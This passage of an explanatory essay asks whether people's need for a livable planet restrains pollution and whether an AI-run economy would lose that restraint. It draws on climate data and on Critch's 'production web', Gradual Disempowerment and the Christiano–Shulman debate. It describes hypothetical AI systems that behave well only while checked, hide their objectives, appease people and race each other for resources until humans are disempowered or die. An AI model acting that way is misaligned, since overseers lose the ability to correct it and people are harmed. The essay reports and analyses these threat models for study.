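# Human Dependence on a Livable Planet as a Limit on Pollution, and Whether an AI-Run Economy Would Lack It

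## How human needs could limit damage to the planet

People who run factories, burn fuel and clear forests also have to live with the results. They breathe the same air as everyone else, eat crops that depend on the weather, and work in whatever heat there is. Some writers on AI risk argue that this dependence has limited industrial damage to the planet. Severe damage would sicken workers, ruin harvests and shrink the economy that was causing it, and people would notice and start passing laws well before that point. Machines need neither food nor breathable air. So if AI systems and robots came to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, these writers argue, industry could go on heating and poisoning the planet past the point where people would have stopped it.

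### Where warming stands

Climate change is the main test case, since nearly everyone contributes to it and nobody can permanently escape it by moving. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37 °C above the 1850–1900 average, rising by about 0.27 °C per decade. At that rate it will pass 1.5 °C in about four years, according to a summary by the journal that published the study, *Earth System Science Data* (2026).

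Single years run hotter or cooler than the trend. The first nine months of 2026 averaged about 1.47 °C above the same baseline, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). A strengthening El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that releases stored ocean heat, is likely to push temperatures higher into 2027. The European Union's Copernicus climate service gives a better than 99% chance that 2026 as a whole will average above 1.5 °C, as Pan Yinru (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai. One such year does not breach the Paris Agreement's 1.5 °C goal, which concerns averages over decades.

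The *Emissions Gap Report 2026* of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the latest official assessment of where policy is heading, puts greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, measured as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect (summary reprinted by Desdemona Despair, 2026). That is too close to the 2024 figure for UNEP to say whether emissions rose or fell. Growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016. Current policies lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, or 2.6 °C if governments keep all their latest pledges, according to AFP's report on the assessment in Al-Monitor, *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Seven weeks earlier, another UN report had estimated 2.6 °C under current policies, according to Borenstein's *World to surpass 1.5-degree climate goal 'in the next few years'* (2026), so a difference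 of a few tenths of a degree should not carry much weight.

According to UNEP, five years of emissions at the current rate add around 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C. Because warming is roughly proportional to the total carbon dioxide emitted, an economy that emitted ten times the current rate would add the same 0.1 °C about every six months.

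### What people need to survive

Habitability means the conditions people need to survive outdoors and feed themselves: breathable air, drinkable water, tolerable heat and working agriculture. Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also lists air pressure, low radiation and the absence of poisons. Critch and Krueger stress that these conditions are narrow compared with the range in which machines can run. Machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars, places people can visit only inside other machines.

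Climate change pushes most directly against the body's limit for heat. The body keeps its core near 37 °C by sweating, and sweat cools only if it evaporates, so humidity matters as much as temperature. Physiologists combine the two in the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. The climate scientists Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber proposed in 2010 that people cannot survive more than some hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, even resting in the shade, because the body can no longer shed the heat it makes. That limit now looks too high. In laboratory experiments at Pennsylvania State University, published in 2022, healthy young adults doing light activity began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid air, and at lower readings in dry air. Old and sick people die in conditions well below either figure. According to a preliminary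 WMO count reported by Jeong Jong-o (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24, heat, drought and wildfires in Europe caused more than 30,000 excess deaths in 2026.

Industry is much more likely to make air unbreathable by adding pollutants such as smoke or toxic gas than by using up the oxygen. Oxygen makes up about 21% of the air, and burning all the world's fossil fuel would use up only a few percent of that oxygen. People can also live with much less, as some do permanently at around 5,000 meters in the Andes, where each breath carries little more than half the oxygen it would at sea level.

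The limit set by food is harder to reduce to one number. An adult needs over 2,000 kilocalories a day, nearly all of it from crops or from animals that eat crops. Some staple crops are more sensitive to heat than people are. Maize yields, for example, drop sharply with time spent above about 30 °C. But stored grain and trade can cover a bad harvest in one region, so the limit depends on how many regions' harvests fail at the same time and for how long.

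A place can also become uninhabitable while the rest of the world stays livable. UNEP warned in a September 2026 report, covered by Health Policy Watch in *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*, that for small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun". Rising seas there turn fresh water salty and push floods further inland. These islands produce a tiny share of world emissions. When UNEP published its October assessment, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst". This is a problem for the argument about human dependence, because harm to people can only slow pollution if it reaches, or at least worries, the people who can cut it.

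### The human brake

The human brake is any process by which harm to people, or the prospect of it, reduces the pollution that causes the harm. People can act as a brake in three roles. As workers, they supply the labor that industry runs on, so industry slows when they fall ill, die or cannot work in the heat. As consumers, they buy less of what industry makes when damage leaves them poorer, and some choose to avoid polluting products. As decision-makers (managers, shareholders, voters, officials), they can order a plant to close or to fit a filter to its chimney.

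Part of the brake on pollution is an automatic slowdown. Environmental damage lowers output or population, and emissions fall with them, even if nobody decides to pollute less. For example, when a drought kills a farmer's wheat, the combine harvester and grain trucks burn no diesel harvesting and hauling it. But damage can also raise emissions. A heatwave that shuts a building site also makes millions of households turn on their air conditioners, and emissions may rise if the electricity comes from coal.

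Part of this limit is deliberate restraint, which people exercise through purchases, management, votes, law or treaties. For example, parents whose children cough because they live downwind of a coal plant might vote for a mayor who promises to close it. Governments can also act together to limit pollution globally. In 1987 they agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Critch and Krueger point out that this was only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. Forster and colleagues report that emissions of those gases have fallen substantially since the 1990s, although the decline has stalled over the past decade.

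The Montreal case also shows that people can restrain pollution in response to a forecast, whereas an automatic slowdown starts only after the damage has arrived. This difference matters a great deal for carbon dioxide, which stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so closing a factory in 2080 does not remove what it emitted in 2030. UNEP now considers it unavoidable that warming will overshoot 1.5 °C. Returning to that level by 2100 would mean removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and UNEP is not sure that this can be done at that scale.

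UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion. If governments fully carry out their new pledges, world emissions would fall 11–15% below the 2025 level by 2035. The most ambitious path UNEP still considers possible requires a 45% cut. Not all cuts come from restraint, either. Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and someone who installs solar panels because they are cheap may not be thinking about harvests.

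### How a feedback adds up

Both forms of the brake are negative feedbacks. In a feedback, a change has effects that then alter the change itself. Negative feedback shrinks the original change, which is usually desirable here, while positive feedback enlarges it.

The gain of a feedback is the fraction of an initial change that it adds (positive gain) or removes (negative gain) on each round. Take an initial change of size C and a gain of g. The first round adds g × C. That addition sets off its own response, g × g × C, and so on, which makes the total C × (1 + g + g² + g³ + …). When g lies between −1 and 1 this series settles to a simple result:

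total change = initial change / (1 − gain)

Wetlands are an example of positive feedback, because they give off more methane as they warm, and the methane causes further warming. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that this added the equivalent of 0.16–0.20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in the 2010s, compared with the decade before. That is a small effect, but if all such effects together had a gain of 0.5, and industry's emissions would warm the planet by 1 °C without them, the feedback would add 0.5 °C, then 0.25 °C, then 0.125 °C, and so on, for total warming of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 °C. As the gain approaches 1, the total grows without limit.

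If the human brake has a gain of −0.25, again an invented number, emissions that would have warmed the planet by 1 °C do enough damage to cut output, and the lost output reduces the warming by 0.25 °C. Less warming means less damage, so the economy recovers a little and adds back 0.0625 °C. These adjustments keep shrinking, and warming settles at 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 °C. The overall reduction is a fifth rather than a quarter because output partly recovers as the damage falls.

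No finite gain brings the total down to zero. Holding warming to a tenth of what it would otherwise be would take a gain of −9. (With a gain stronger than −1, the rounds no longer converge, but the formula still gives the balance point if the economy adjusts gradually.) So a constant negative feedback reduces damage but doesn't cap it. For human dependence on the planet to work as a real limit, the gain has to get stronger as the damage gets worse, for example from barely noticeable at 1 °C to very strong at 6 °C. That is plausible, since hunger and deadly heat would disrupt an economy far more than a slightly warmer summer does. Economists' estimates of the gain vary a good deal.

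### Two claims in one argument

The argument about an AI-run economy makes two claims, and showing that one is true does not establish the other. The first is that human dependence on a habitable planet has helped limit climate damage so far. The second is that this limit would be missing if AI ran the economy.

Even if fear for harvests and health lies behind every climate law now in force, an economy run by AI might still have to limit its pollution. Its machines could be working for owners and customers who need to eat and would therefore instruct them to pollute less. Heat and dirty water might also damage the machines themselves early enough to make limits necessary.

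The claim about the past could also be false while the claim about the future is true. People's need for a livable planet may have done almost nothing to limit damage so far, because the price of fuel and the modest size of the economy kept damage low, and still be what would have stopped a far larger industry at 5 or 6 °C of warming. A fuse is similar. If a house goes fifty years without drawing enough current to blow its fuse, the fuse is not the reason the house hasn't burned down, but removing it would be dangerous if a much heavier load were then connected.

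The two claims also need different evidence. Records of emissions, laws and output bear on the claim about the past, but they are ambiguous. Deliberate restraint could explain the slowdown in emissions growth since 2016, and cheaper solar panels could explain it about equally well. No records exist for the claim about the future. The Earth has stayed habitable for as long as people have existed, but people did the work and gave the orders throughout that time.

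Some writers argue that machine industry would have no reason to stop when the damage reached the limit of what humans can tolerate. Others expect industry to stay bound by human needs as long as AI works for people, which depends on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it works for want. Still others argue that human need was never what limited climate damage, so an economy without it would lose little restraint.

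## The view that machine industry would have no reason to stop

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2020 that automated industry could make the Earth uninhabitable without anyone intending it. In his earlier writing, he attributed this risk mainly to competition between companies. By 2024 he was also worried about people who would not mind if machines replaced humanity. Other writers have reached similar conclusions through economic and political arguments.

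### Human fragility

Critch and the machine learning researcher David Krueger set out what they call the human fragility argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. It concerns "prepotent" AI technology, which would change the Earth at least as much as people have and which people could not stop even if they all agreed to try. They argue that most of the states the Earth could end up in would kill people, so prepotent technology that nobody has made safe will probably bring about one of those states. Machines could keep operating in many of those states, as they already do under the sea and in space.

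An uninhabitable Earth can be likely even if each way of reaching it is unlikely. Suppose people depend on ten separate conditions, such as tolerable heat and drinkable water, and each has a 10% chance of failing (an invented figure). If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Changes that build up are the most dangerous, because even a small change in the same direction every year eventually takes the planet outside any fixed range.

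Critch and Krueger compare the result to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be deadly to humans. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because machine industry would start on a habitable planet and people would design at least its early versions. Critch and Krueger accept that careful design could keep conditions survivable for humans. They write that the odds depend on how much effort people put into it, but they don't estimate them.

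The fact that some machines work in hostile places also doesn't show that industry as a whole could. A rover can drive around on Mars, but people on Earth built it, and nothing on Mars could build another. Industry may need milder conditions than its toughest machines do, if only to get rid of its waste heat.

An economy could become unstoppable in Critch and Krueger's sense even if no single AI system in it was. They imagine self-running companies, perhaps first in finance or manufacturing and later in mining, oil drilling and forestry. If such companies could keep an economy growing without people, people would lose their "trade leverage", the influence they have because companies need what they offer. The companies' waste and resource use would then be hazardous to people by default. To prevent this, the leading companies would have to agree to protect people for some reason other than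 what people produce.

### The production web

Critch turned this possibility into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). The story begins with software that studies a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. It spreads through nearly every industry, replacing managers and some chief executives, because companies that don't use it fall behind.

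The most automated companies can also make deals faster, so they increasingly trade with each other. Companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities join with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. They form what Critch calls a production web, which can run without input from companies outside it. One of these companies produces a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

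Nobody stops the companies at this point, in large part because most people are doing well. The companies sell them plentiful goods at very low prices. Regulators enforcing competition law look for harm to consumers, and cheap goods don't seem harmful. The companies have also started paying each other in purely digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Each company roughly aims to maximize production in its own industry. Its actual objectives are encoded in large networks of parameters that were once trained to produce good business results, and nobody can read them. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

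By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies no longer gain anything by appeasing anyone. They gradually deplete or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

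This last step is a single sentence in the story, with no indication of how large an industry it would require. Oxygen is a poor example because burning fuel barely reduces the supply. Farmland and fresh water are much more plausible examples because industry already competes with people for both.

Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. When people ask their governments to shut the production web down, the governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

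All three versions end the same way, so Critch argues that it hardly matters which company or machine takes which step. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, a company that cut its output to protect a river would lose business to its rivals, and the river would be no cleaner.

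Competition between human-run companies already works like this, though, and governments respond by setting the same pollution limits for every company. So the scenario depends at least as much on governments failing as on machines. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, two researchers who have debated it with Critch, doubt that owners and governments would let it go that far.

### Industries that serve people and industries that do not

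In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch calls this process "industrial dehumanization" and divides the economy in two. The machine economy consists of the industries needed to create and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people and not machines, such as health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and environmental stewardship. In his picture, the work of keeping the planet livable shrinks along with farming and medicine as the machine economy grows.

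Critch estimated in 2024 that humanity had an 85% chance of not surviving the development of AI. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to people losing control of one of the first AI systems able to do most human work, and the other 50 to industrial dehumanization. He thought that people would most likely lose control of the Earth through industrial dehumanization between 2030 and 2040, and that the last of them would die between 2040 and 2050. The 50% figure is a personal judgment, not based on a model. It covers deaths from pollution, resource depletion and war together, so it can't be used as an estimate for pollution alone.

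In the 2024 essay, Critch gives a different reason for expecting nobody to stop the process. He expects 1–10% of people to go along with it willingly, gaining power as they do, until machines replace them too. He calls their attitude successionism. Some would welcome machines as humanity's heirs, and others would be too focused on short-term goals to care. Critch compares the second group to oil executives who do nothing about global warming. But oil executives need food and tolerable weather as much as anyone, so the comparison suggests that needing a livable planet is a weak motive for restraint.

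Critch estimates, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, that more than 1% and perhaps as many as 10% of AI developers hold successionist views. In a 2026 interview on the podcast Manifold, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety work, put the figure at 10–15% for people at the core of the big AI companies. Neither figure comes from a survey. The two men founded a health care company together, so their impressions may not be independent.

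If Critch is right about successionists, AI that obeys its users would not solve the problem, because some users wouldn't mind if people died out. His remedy is to build up industries that depend on people staying alive and well. A hospital company would have no market without people, so it has a commercial reason to lobby for laws that protect them. Critch runs such a company, so he has a stake in the remedy. But the idea makes sense, because it would create a paid lobby for human survival like those that oil and mining already have.

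### Losing farmland to machines

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe in more detail how people could die out by accident. They present this as something to avoid and don't claim it will happen. In their scenario, humanoid robots become common from 2027. People make friends with them, and some countries grant them legal rights and eventually let them run for office. In 2030 robots begin to take jobs as legal persons, and soon they make and buy most of the economy's output. People become a minority of consumers and of voters.

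In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels and other machine infrastructure becomes more profitable than growing crops. Food runs short. Pollution that is toxic to people also increases in some regions, since it is "of no consequence to machines". People protest, but robots greatly outnumber them, and machines kill those who turn to violence. Most of the others die within a few years of the world abandoning agriculture.

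Pollution plays only a small part in this. Most of the deaths are from hunger, because machines outbid people for land. The solar panels might even slow global warming. An economy could therefore make the Earth uninhabitable for people while keeping its emissions low, and a limit on pollution would not prevent this.

It would take a very large economy to cover the world's farmland with solar panels. There are roughly 15 million square kilometers of cropland, and a solar farm produces about 5–10 watts per square meter of land, averaged over day and night. Panels on all the cropland would therefore supply 75–150 terawatts, about four to eight times as much energy as the world uses now. Panels also work better in deserts, where hardly anyone grows food, so a sensible planner would fill those first. But poor people would go hungry long before all the cropland was covered.

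Tallinn expects the same contest for land. In the Manifold interview, he described data centers competing with farms and the farms losing, because AI has no interest in agriculture or health care. He also thinks the process could reinforce itself, because people who lose their jobs have less to spend, which gives companies less reason to serve them. But he said the version he laid out, in which the economy turns step by step from serving people to serving AI, is probably not very likely because it involves too many steps.

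Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how a market could stop supplying what people need to live. Companies produce for whoever can pay. If AI systems control most of the spending, they bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials, and companies switch from goods people need to more profitable ones. The supply chains for human necessities then break down. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen gradually and unevenly, with rising prices as the earliest sign. Entertainment could stay cheap throughout because it would mostly need computing power, so people might be able to afford endless virtual worlds while struggling to buy bread.

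They also describe a milder outcome in which people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in the economy. These people could still outbid data centers for basics such as food, so the severe outcome requires people to lose most of their income as well as their jobs.

### The argument in seven premises

None of these works sets out the whole argument about human dependence and pollution, so the version below combines parts from different works.

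1. People can survive only in a much narrower range of conditions than machines can. Critch and Krueger state this.
2. A large enough industry will push conditions outside that range unless something limits it. Critch and Krueger state this too, as a likelihood.
3. Human need for a livable planet has so far helped to limit the damage. A reader has to supply this premise. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to it when they write that societies in the past eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.
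4. This limit works because industry depends on people as workers, consumers and decision-makers. Kulveit and colleagues say this about human interests in general, and a reader has to apply it to pollution.
5. Automation can end that dependence in all three roles. Critch, Tsimerman, Tallinn and Kulveit and colleagues all state this.
6. Nothing else would limit the damage instead. The texts state only part of this. Critch and Krueger think a machine economy would be dangerous by default, but they allow that its companies might agree to protect people. Critch and Tsimerman say that pollution toxic to people wouldn't matter to machines, which leaves open whether heat or dirty water would.
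7. People would not stop the process in time. Critch's stories include this, and Kulveit and colleagues argue for it.

If all seven are true, machine industry would damage the planet beyond the point at which a human economy would have stopped.

Someone who rejects the two premises about how human need limits industry (3 and 4) can still believe that machine industry would make the Earth uninhabitable, because the human fragility argument doesn't require people to have protected the planet in the past. But they can't claim that a machine economy would lack a limit that today's economy has, since on their view that limit never existed.

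### Comparisons with climate change

To support that contrast with a comparison to climate change, a writer would have to argue that warming limits itself, because the people who cause it also suffer from it, and that damage by machines would not. Writers on AI risk do compare the two, but usually to make a different point.

Critch and Krueger compare AI developers with countries that keep emitting carbon because it suits their own economies, despite the danger of everyone doing so at once. They argue that separate groups can jointly cause a disaster that none of them would choose. But the people in all of those countries need a stable climate, so if anything, the comparison counts against the idea that human need holds polluters back.

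Critch and Krueger raise a similar difficulty in the same report when they ask what would happen if half of humanity could suddenly think a thousand times faster. They suggest that the environment could collapse quickly if polluting industries sped up the most. The people in this example still have to breathe and eat, but that need could fail to limit pollution if industry did its damage faster than people could pass laws against it. An AI-run economy might be dangerous for the same reason, even if people who wanted to live owned every machine in it.

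Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) calls the danger from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "an environmental risk" that, like climate change, could harm every living creature. The comparison concerns who would suffer and does not address whether either danger limits itself.

Tallinn put AI at the top of his list of threats to human survival and left climate change out of his top three in Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), an interview with the organization he co-founded. He thought climate change could plausibly wipe out humanity, but probably not within 50 years, whereas AI could do so within 10 or 50. He also expected well-designed AI to make the other risks easier to manage. Neither reason for working on AI first depends on the claim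 that humans' need for a livable planet slows climate change.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, write that AI could be a greater risk than climate change. They tie this risk to the environment and blame the pursuit of endless economic growth. If AI made the economy grow explosively, they argue, efficiency gains could not keep up with rising resource use. In one of their examples, AI makes goods so cheap that people consume far more of them and ecosystems collapse. The consumers in that example are people, and their need for a livable planet does not stop them. They also point out that people already know how to deal with climate change, by no longer burning fossil fuels, and have not done it.

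### Workers, consumers and decision-makers

Automation would weaken the three human roles in different ways. The effect on workers is the easiest to calculate. Economists often describe production with a simple formula:

output = technology × capital^(1 − s) × labor^s

Here s is the share of income that goes to workers, which Kulveit and colleagues put at around 60% in the United States for over a century. Suppose extreme heat cuts the labor supply by 10% and leaves the machines unharmed. Output falls to 0.9^0.6 of its earlier level, a loss of about 6%. If automation had cut the workers' share to 5%, output would fall only to 0.9^0.05, a loss of about 0.5%, and this part of the automatic slowdown would be less than a tenth as strong.

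People matter to industry as consumers even when they don't work. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who in 1960 imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output that ruins its owner by making bottles nobody buys. The waste ends when the owner's money runs out. In the production web, machine-run companies can keep buying from each other, so a drop in human spending no longer stops the factory. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If people halved their purchases, total demand would fall by about 35% today, but by only 3.5% if they accounted for 7% of demand.

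The argument depends most on people losing their role as decision-makers. An economy could automate every job and still stay within human limits if people kept the power to close a plant or ban a chemical. But if people still worked and shopped but had no say over industry, the only limit left would be the automatic slowdown, which begins after the damage has occurred.

Work and spending matter here mainly because they help people keep their political power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and run offices, and have had to offer them something in return. They cite oil-rich states, where governments live on oil money and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police might listen even less. But political power depends less on work than this suggests.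 Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but they can still vote, and politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions.

People would therefore have to lose their political power separately, and the stories differ on how. In Critch's version with the automated banks, countries relax their rules one after another to keep up with their neighbors. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people extend political rights to robots, which then outnumber them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. They also warn that the obvious protection, having the state share out the wealth AI creates, could backfire, because people would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

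## The view that industry will stay bound while AI works for people

Industry can keep the air breathable even if its machines don't need it to be. A coal plant doesn't need clean air to run, but it has filters on its chimney because people wanted them. If AI systems do what people want, people will keep asking for the food and air they need, and will keep getting them. On this view, automation would weaken the automatic slowdown, but deliberate limits on pollution would continue.

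The main debate about this took place in 2021, in the comments under Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where he told the story of the production web. Carl Shulman and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the story could happen only if AI systems badly failed the people they worked for. Critch thought it could happen even if each system served its owner fairly well.

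### Why an AI would let its owners starve

Christiano accepts much of the story. He expects competition to push companies to automate fully, trade with each other and reinvest most of what they earn. But a company that served its shareholders would do all of this too, and the shareholders would then spend the proceeds on whatever they wanted, including food. So even if competition fills the world with factories, it doesn't explain why their owners would get nothing from them.

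Christiano finds the ending especially strange. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out while the machines go on building factories and supplying electricity, so the companies can evidently still solve supply problems. He asks why, if their AI systems worked for people, they wouldn't put the same effort into food and oxygen once these ran short, and why an automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

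Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection. She wrote that the software in the story fails its own users, which is ordinary misalignment. If each AI did serve its owner, owners could also ask their AIs to work out agreements with other companies.

But loyalty to an owner protects the owner's food supply better than it protects the air. A shareholder gets the whole benefit of a meal, while most of the harm from the company's smoke falls on other people. A loyal AI might therefore keep its owner well fed and go on polluting, as many loyal human managers have done.

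### What it costs to keep people alive

Competition can eliminate owners who look after people only if looking after people slows their growth a lot. Christiano thinks it slows them very little. In his example, people save 99% of their income on average, but one person saves only 95%. He says that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half.

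In the simplest model, wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income its owner saves. If the economy grows by a factor of G while the average saver saves a fraction S, someone who saves a fraction s is left with:

share kept = G^(s/S − 1)

For Christiano's numbers this is 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69, so the share falls by 31%. He doesn't show his working, but a rougher calculation comes closer to his figure. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13 doublings. If the low saver keeps 95% of their wealth at each doubling while others keep 99%, their share shrinks by about 4% each time, which compounds to a fall of 42%. Either way, the low saver ends up thousands of times richer. Christiano adds that taxes usually move far more than this from high savers to low savers, and that wars take far more still.

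People who become thousands of times richer may not be able to buy much more land, because the supply of land doesn't grow with the economy. If the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, someone whose share of that wealth has fallen by 31% can afford 31% less land. People could probably manage with that much less, given how much farmland is now used to feed animals.

The cost of feeding and housing people is roughly fixed, so it takes a smaller share of output as the economy grows. Even if keeping everyone at today's standard of living cost as much as the world's entire output today, it would take 10% of output after tenfold growth, 1% after hundredfold growth, and 0.01% after 10,000-fold growth.

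Critch agrees that the cost is tiny in the long run, but he worries about the early years, when companies and countries that ignore human needs could pull ahead of the rest. In the same simple model, a country that starts out spending a fifth of its income on looking after people, never raises that sum and reinvests everything else ends up about 80% as large as a rival that reinvests everything. Nearly all of that gap opens during the first tenfold increase in size.

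The early advantage could still be large. Household and government consumption take up roughly three-quarters of world output today, and a country that started at that level would end up only a quarter as large as a rival that spent nothing on people, which might be enough to lose a war. But such a rival can't exist until automation is well advanced, because a country has to spend on people while they still do its work.

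The cost of limiting pollution, by contrast, rises with output, because a steel industry ten times the size needs about ten times as many filters. If clean production takes 2% of income at every size and slows growth by 2%, a careful producer loses about 17% of its share while the economy grows 10,000-fold. If both figures are 20%, it loses about 84%. The 2% and 20% are invented for illustration. Christiano's argument is therefore safer for food than for air and climate, where it depends on clean production being cheap.

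Christiano cites an older argument of Shulman's about colonizing space to show that the disadvantage stays small even over billions of years. Shulman imagined one civilization that wants to create happy lives and another that only wants to spread. The first can spread almost as fast as the second if it creates those lives only after there are no more galaxies to claim. Carrying the instructions for this might slow its probes by a trillionth, which would put them a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years. The argument doesn't help much with habitability, because people can postpone luxuries for a long time but need breathable air throughout.

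### When boards stop checking

Critch answered Christiano by treating alignment as a matter of degree. An almost perfectly reliable system can still fail if it has to work often enough. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation assumes that errors compound and nobody corrects them, and Critch described how that might happen.

In Critch's account, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to make more decisions alone. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but none can get the others to agree. Critch expects companies to strike bargains more easily over simple aims, such as producing more, than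 over complicated ones, such as protecting human values.

Christiano considers this a clear case of misalignment, not a slight one, because the AI does good things only while someone is checking and knows that its other actions will lead to its owner's death. One participant suggested that the two men might be picturing different kinds of check. If a small team could do the check in a couple of days, a system that went without it would start out only slightly misaligned, and the problem would be haste. If the check took a large share of the effort of training the system, the system was probably never safe to leave alone.

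Another participant gave an example of how two fairly loyal AI systems could ruin the planet together. Each gives 90% of its weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. Both have been trained to settle into a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its behavior alone. If the only equilibrium is an all-out race for resources, they make the Earth uninhabitable, although both would have preferred not to. The participant doubted that very capable systems would end up in such a race, because being bad at striking deals also makes it harder to acquire resources.

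Later defenders of Critch's side raised another problem, which would remain even if alignment were perfect. Owners can't tell by looking whether an AI is loyal, and testing it thoroughly is likely to be expensive. Companies that test carefully would then fall behind companies that release a system because it seems fine.

### Why leaders might treat it like nuclear war

If boards can't agree among themselves, governments can force them to. Shulman pointed out in 2021 that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, together more than half of the world economy at market exchange rates. AI and computing were even more concentrated in these countries. Their governments already regulate companies, and have invaded small countries, for much weaker reasons than impending human extinction. There are few enough of them to negotiate with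 each other, and they are rich enough to accept a large cost and still stay ahead of everyone else.

Shulman's argument depends on AI advisers honest enough not to hide a coming catastrophe from the people they advise. They would tell leaders that uncontrolled competition would probably kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Shulman expects leaders to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, and contrasts this with climate policy, where action would mostly benefit others.

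Leaders treat nuclear war and climate change differently because of how much they personally stand to lose, and how soon. Honest advice can't explain the difference, because leaders have had good climate forecasts for decades. A president who attacks a nuclear power can expect to be dead or governing ruins within days, and no political gain makes up for that. Letting emissions continue for eight years warms the planet by about 0.2 °C at the current rate. Closing coal plants would lose votes immediately, and most of the benefit would go to people in other countries or later decades.

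An economy that made the planet uninhabitable could resemble either case. On Critch's 2024 timetable, the last people die by 2050, so many of the leaders in office would have a large personal stake, because they would expect to die of it themselves. But if the forecast were famine in fifteen years, each government could still wait for the others to act first. Leaders would also be among the last to suffer from a slow decline, since they can afford air conditioning, filtered air and imported food. Shulman's argument is convincing for a catastrophe that arrives suddenly or visibly, but weaker for a gradual one, such as farmland shrinking by 2% a year.

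Shulman thought governments might fail to cope. He wrote that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with loyal advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also warned that the balance could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers could stop them.

Critch asked Shulman how confident he was, as a percentage, that China and the United States would avoid a race to the bottom. Critch himself put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance on a single AI taking over the world. By 2024 he thought roughly comparable outcomes were far more likely.

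In a 2024 podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Shulman developed the idea of trustworthy AI advisers, arguing that they could have helped the world avoid COVID-19, for example by showing which officials and regulations were holding up a vaccine. But he also discussed how hard it would be to prevent coups once AI was central to the army and police, which is a problem for an argument that relies on governments keeping control.

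Good advice also helps only if decision-makers want it. One skeptic, responding to Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote that Hugo Chávez could have asked any of the world's best economists whether price controls would be good for Venezuela, but he imposed them anyway. The skeptic also cited the American officials who outlawed some COVID testing early in the pandemic. They could have seen without a superhuman adviser that this was a bad idea, but they were following procedure and protecting themselves from blame, and they might well have asked an AI to help them do it.

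### People who would accept replacement

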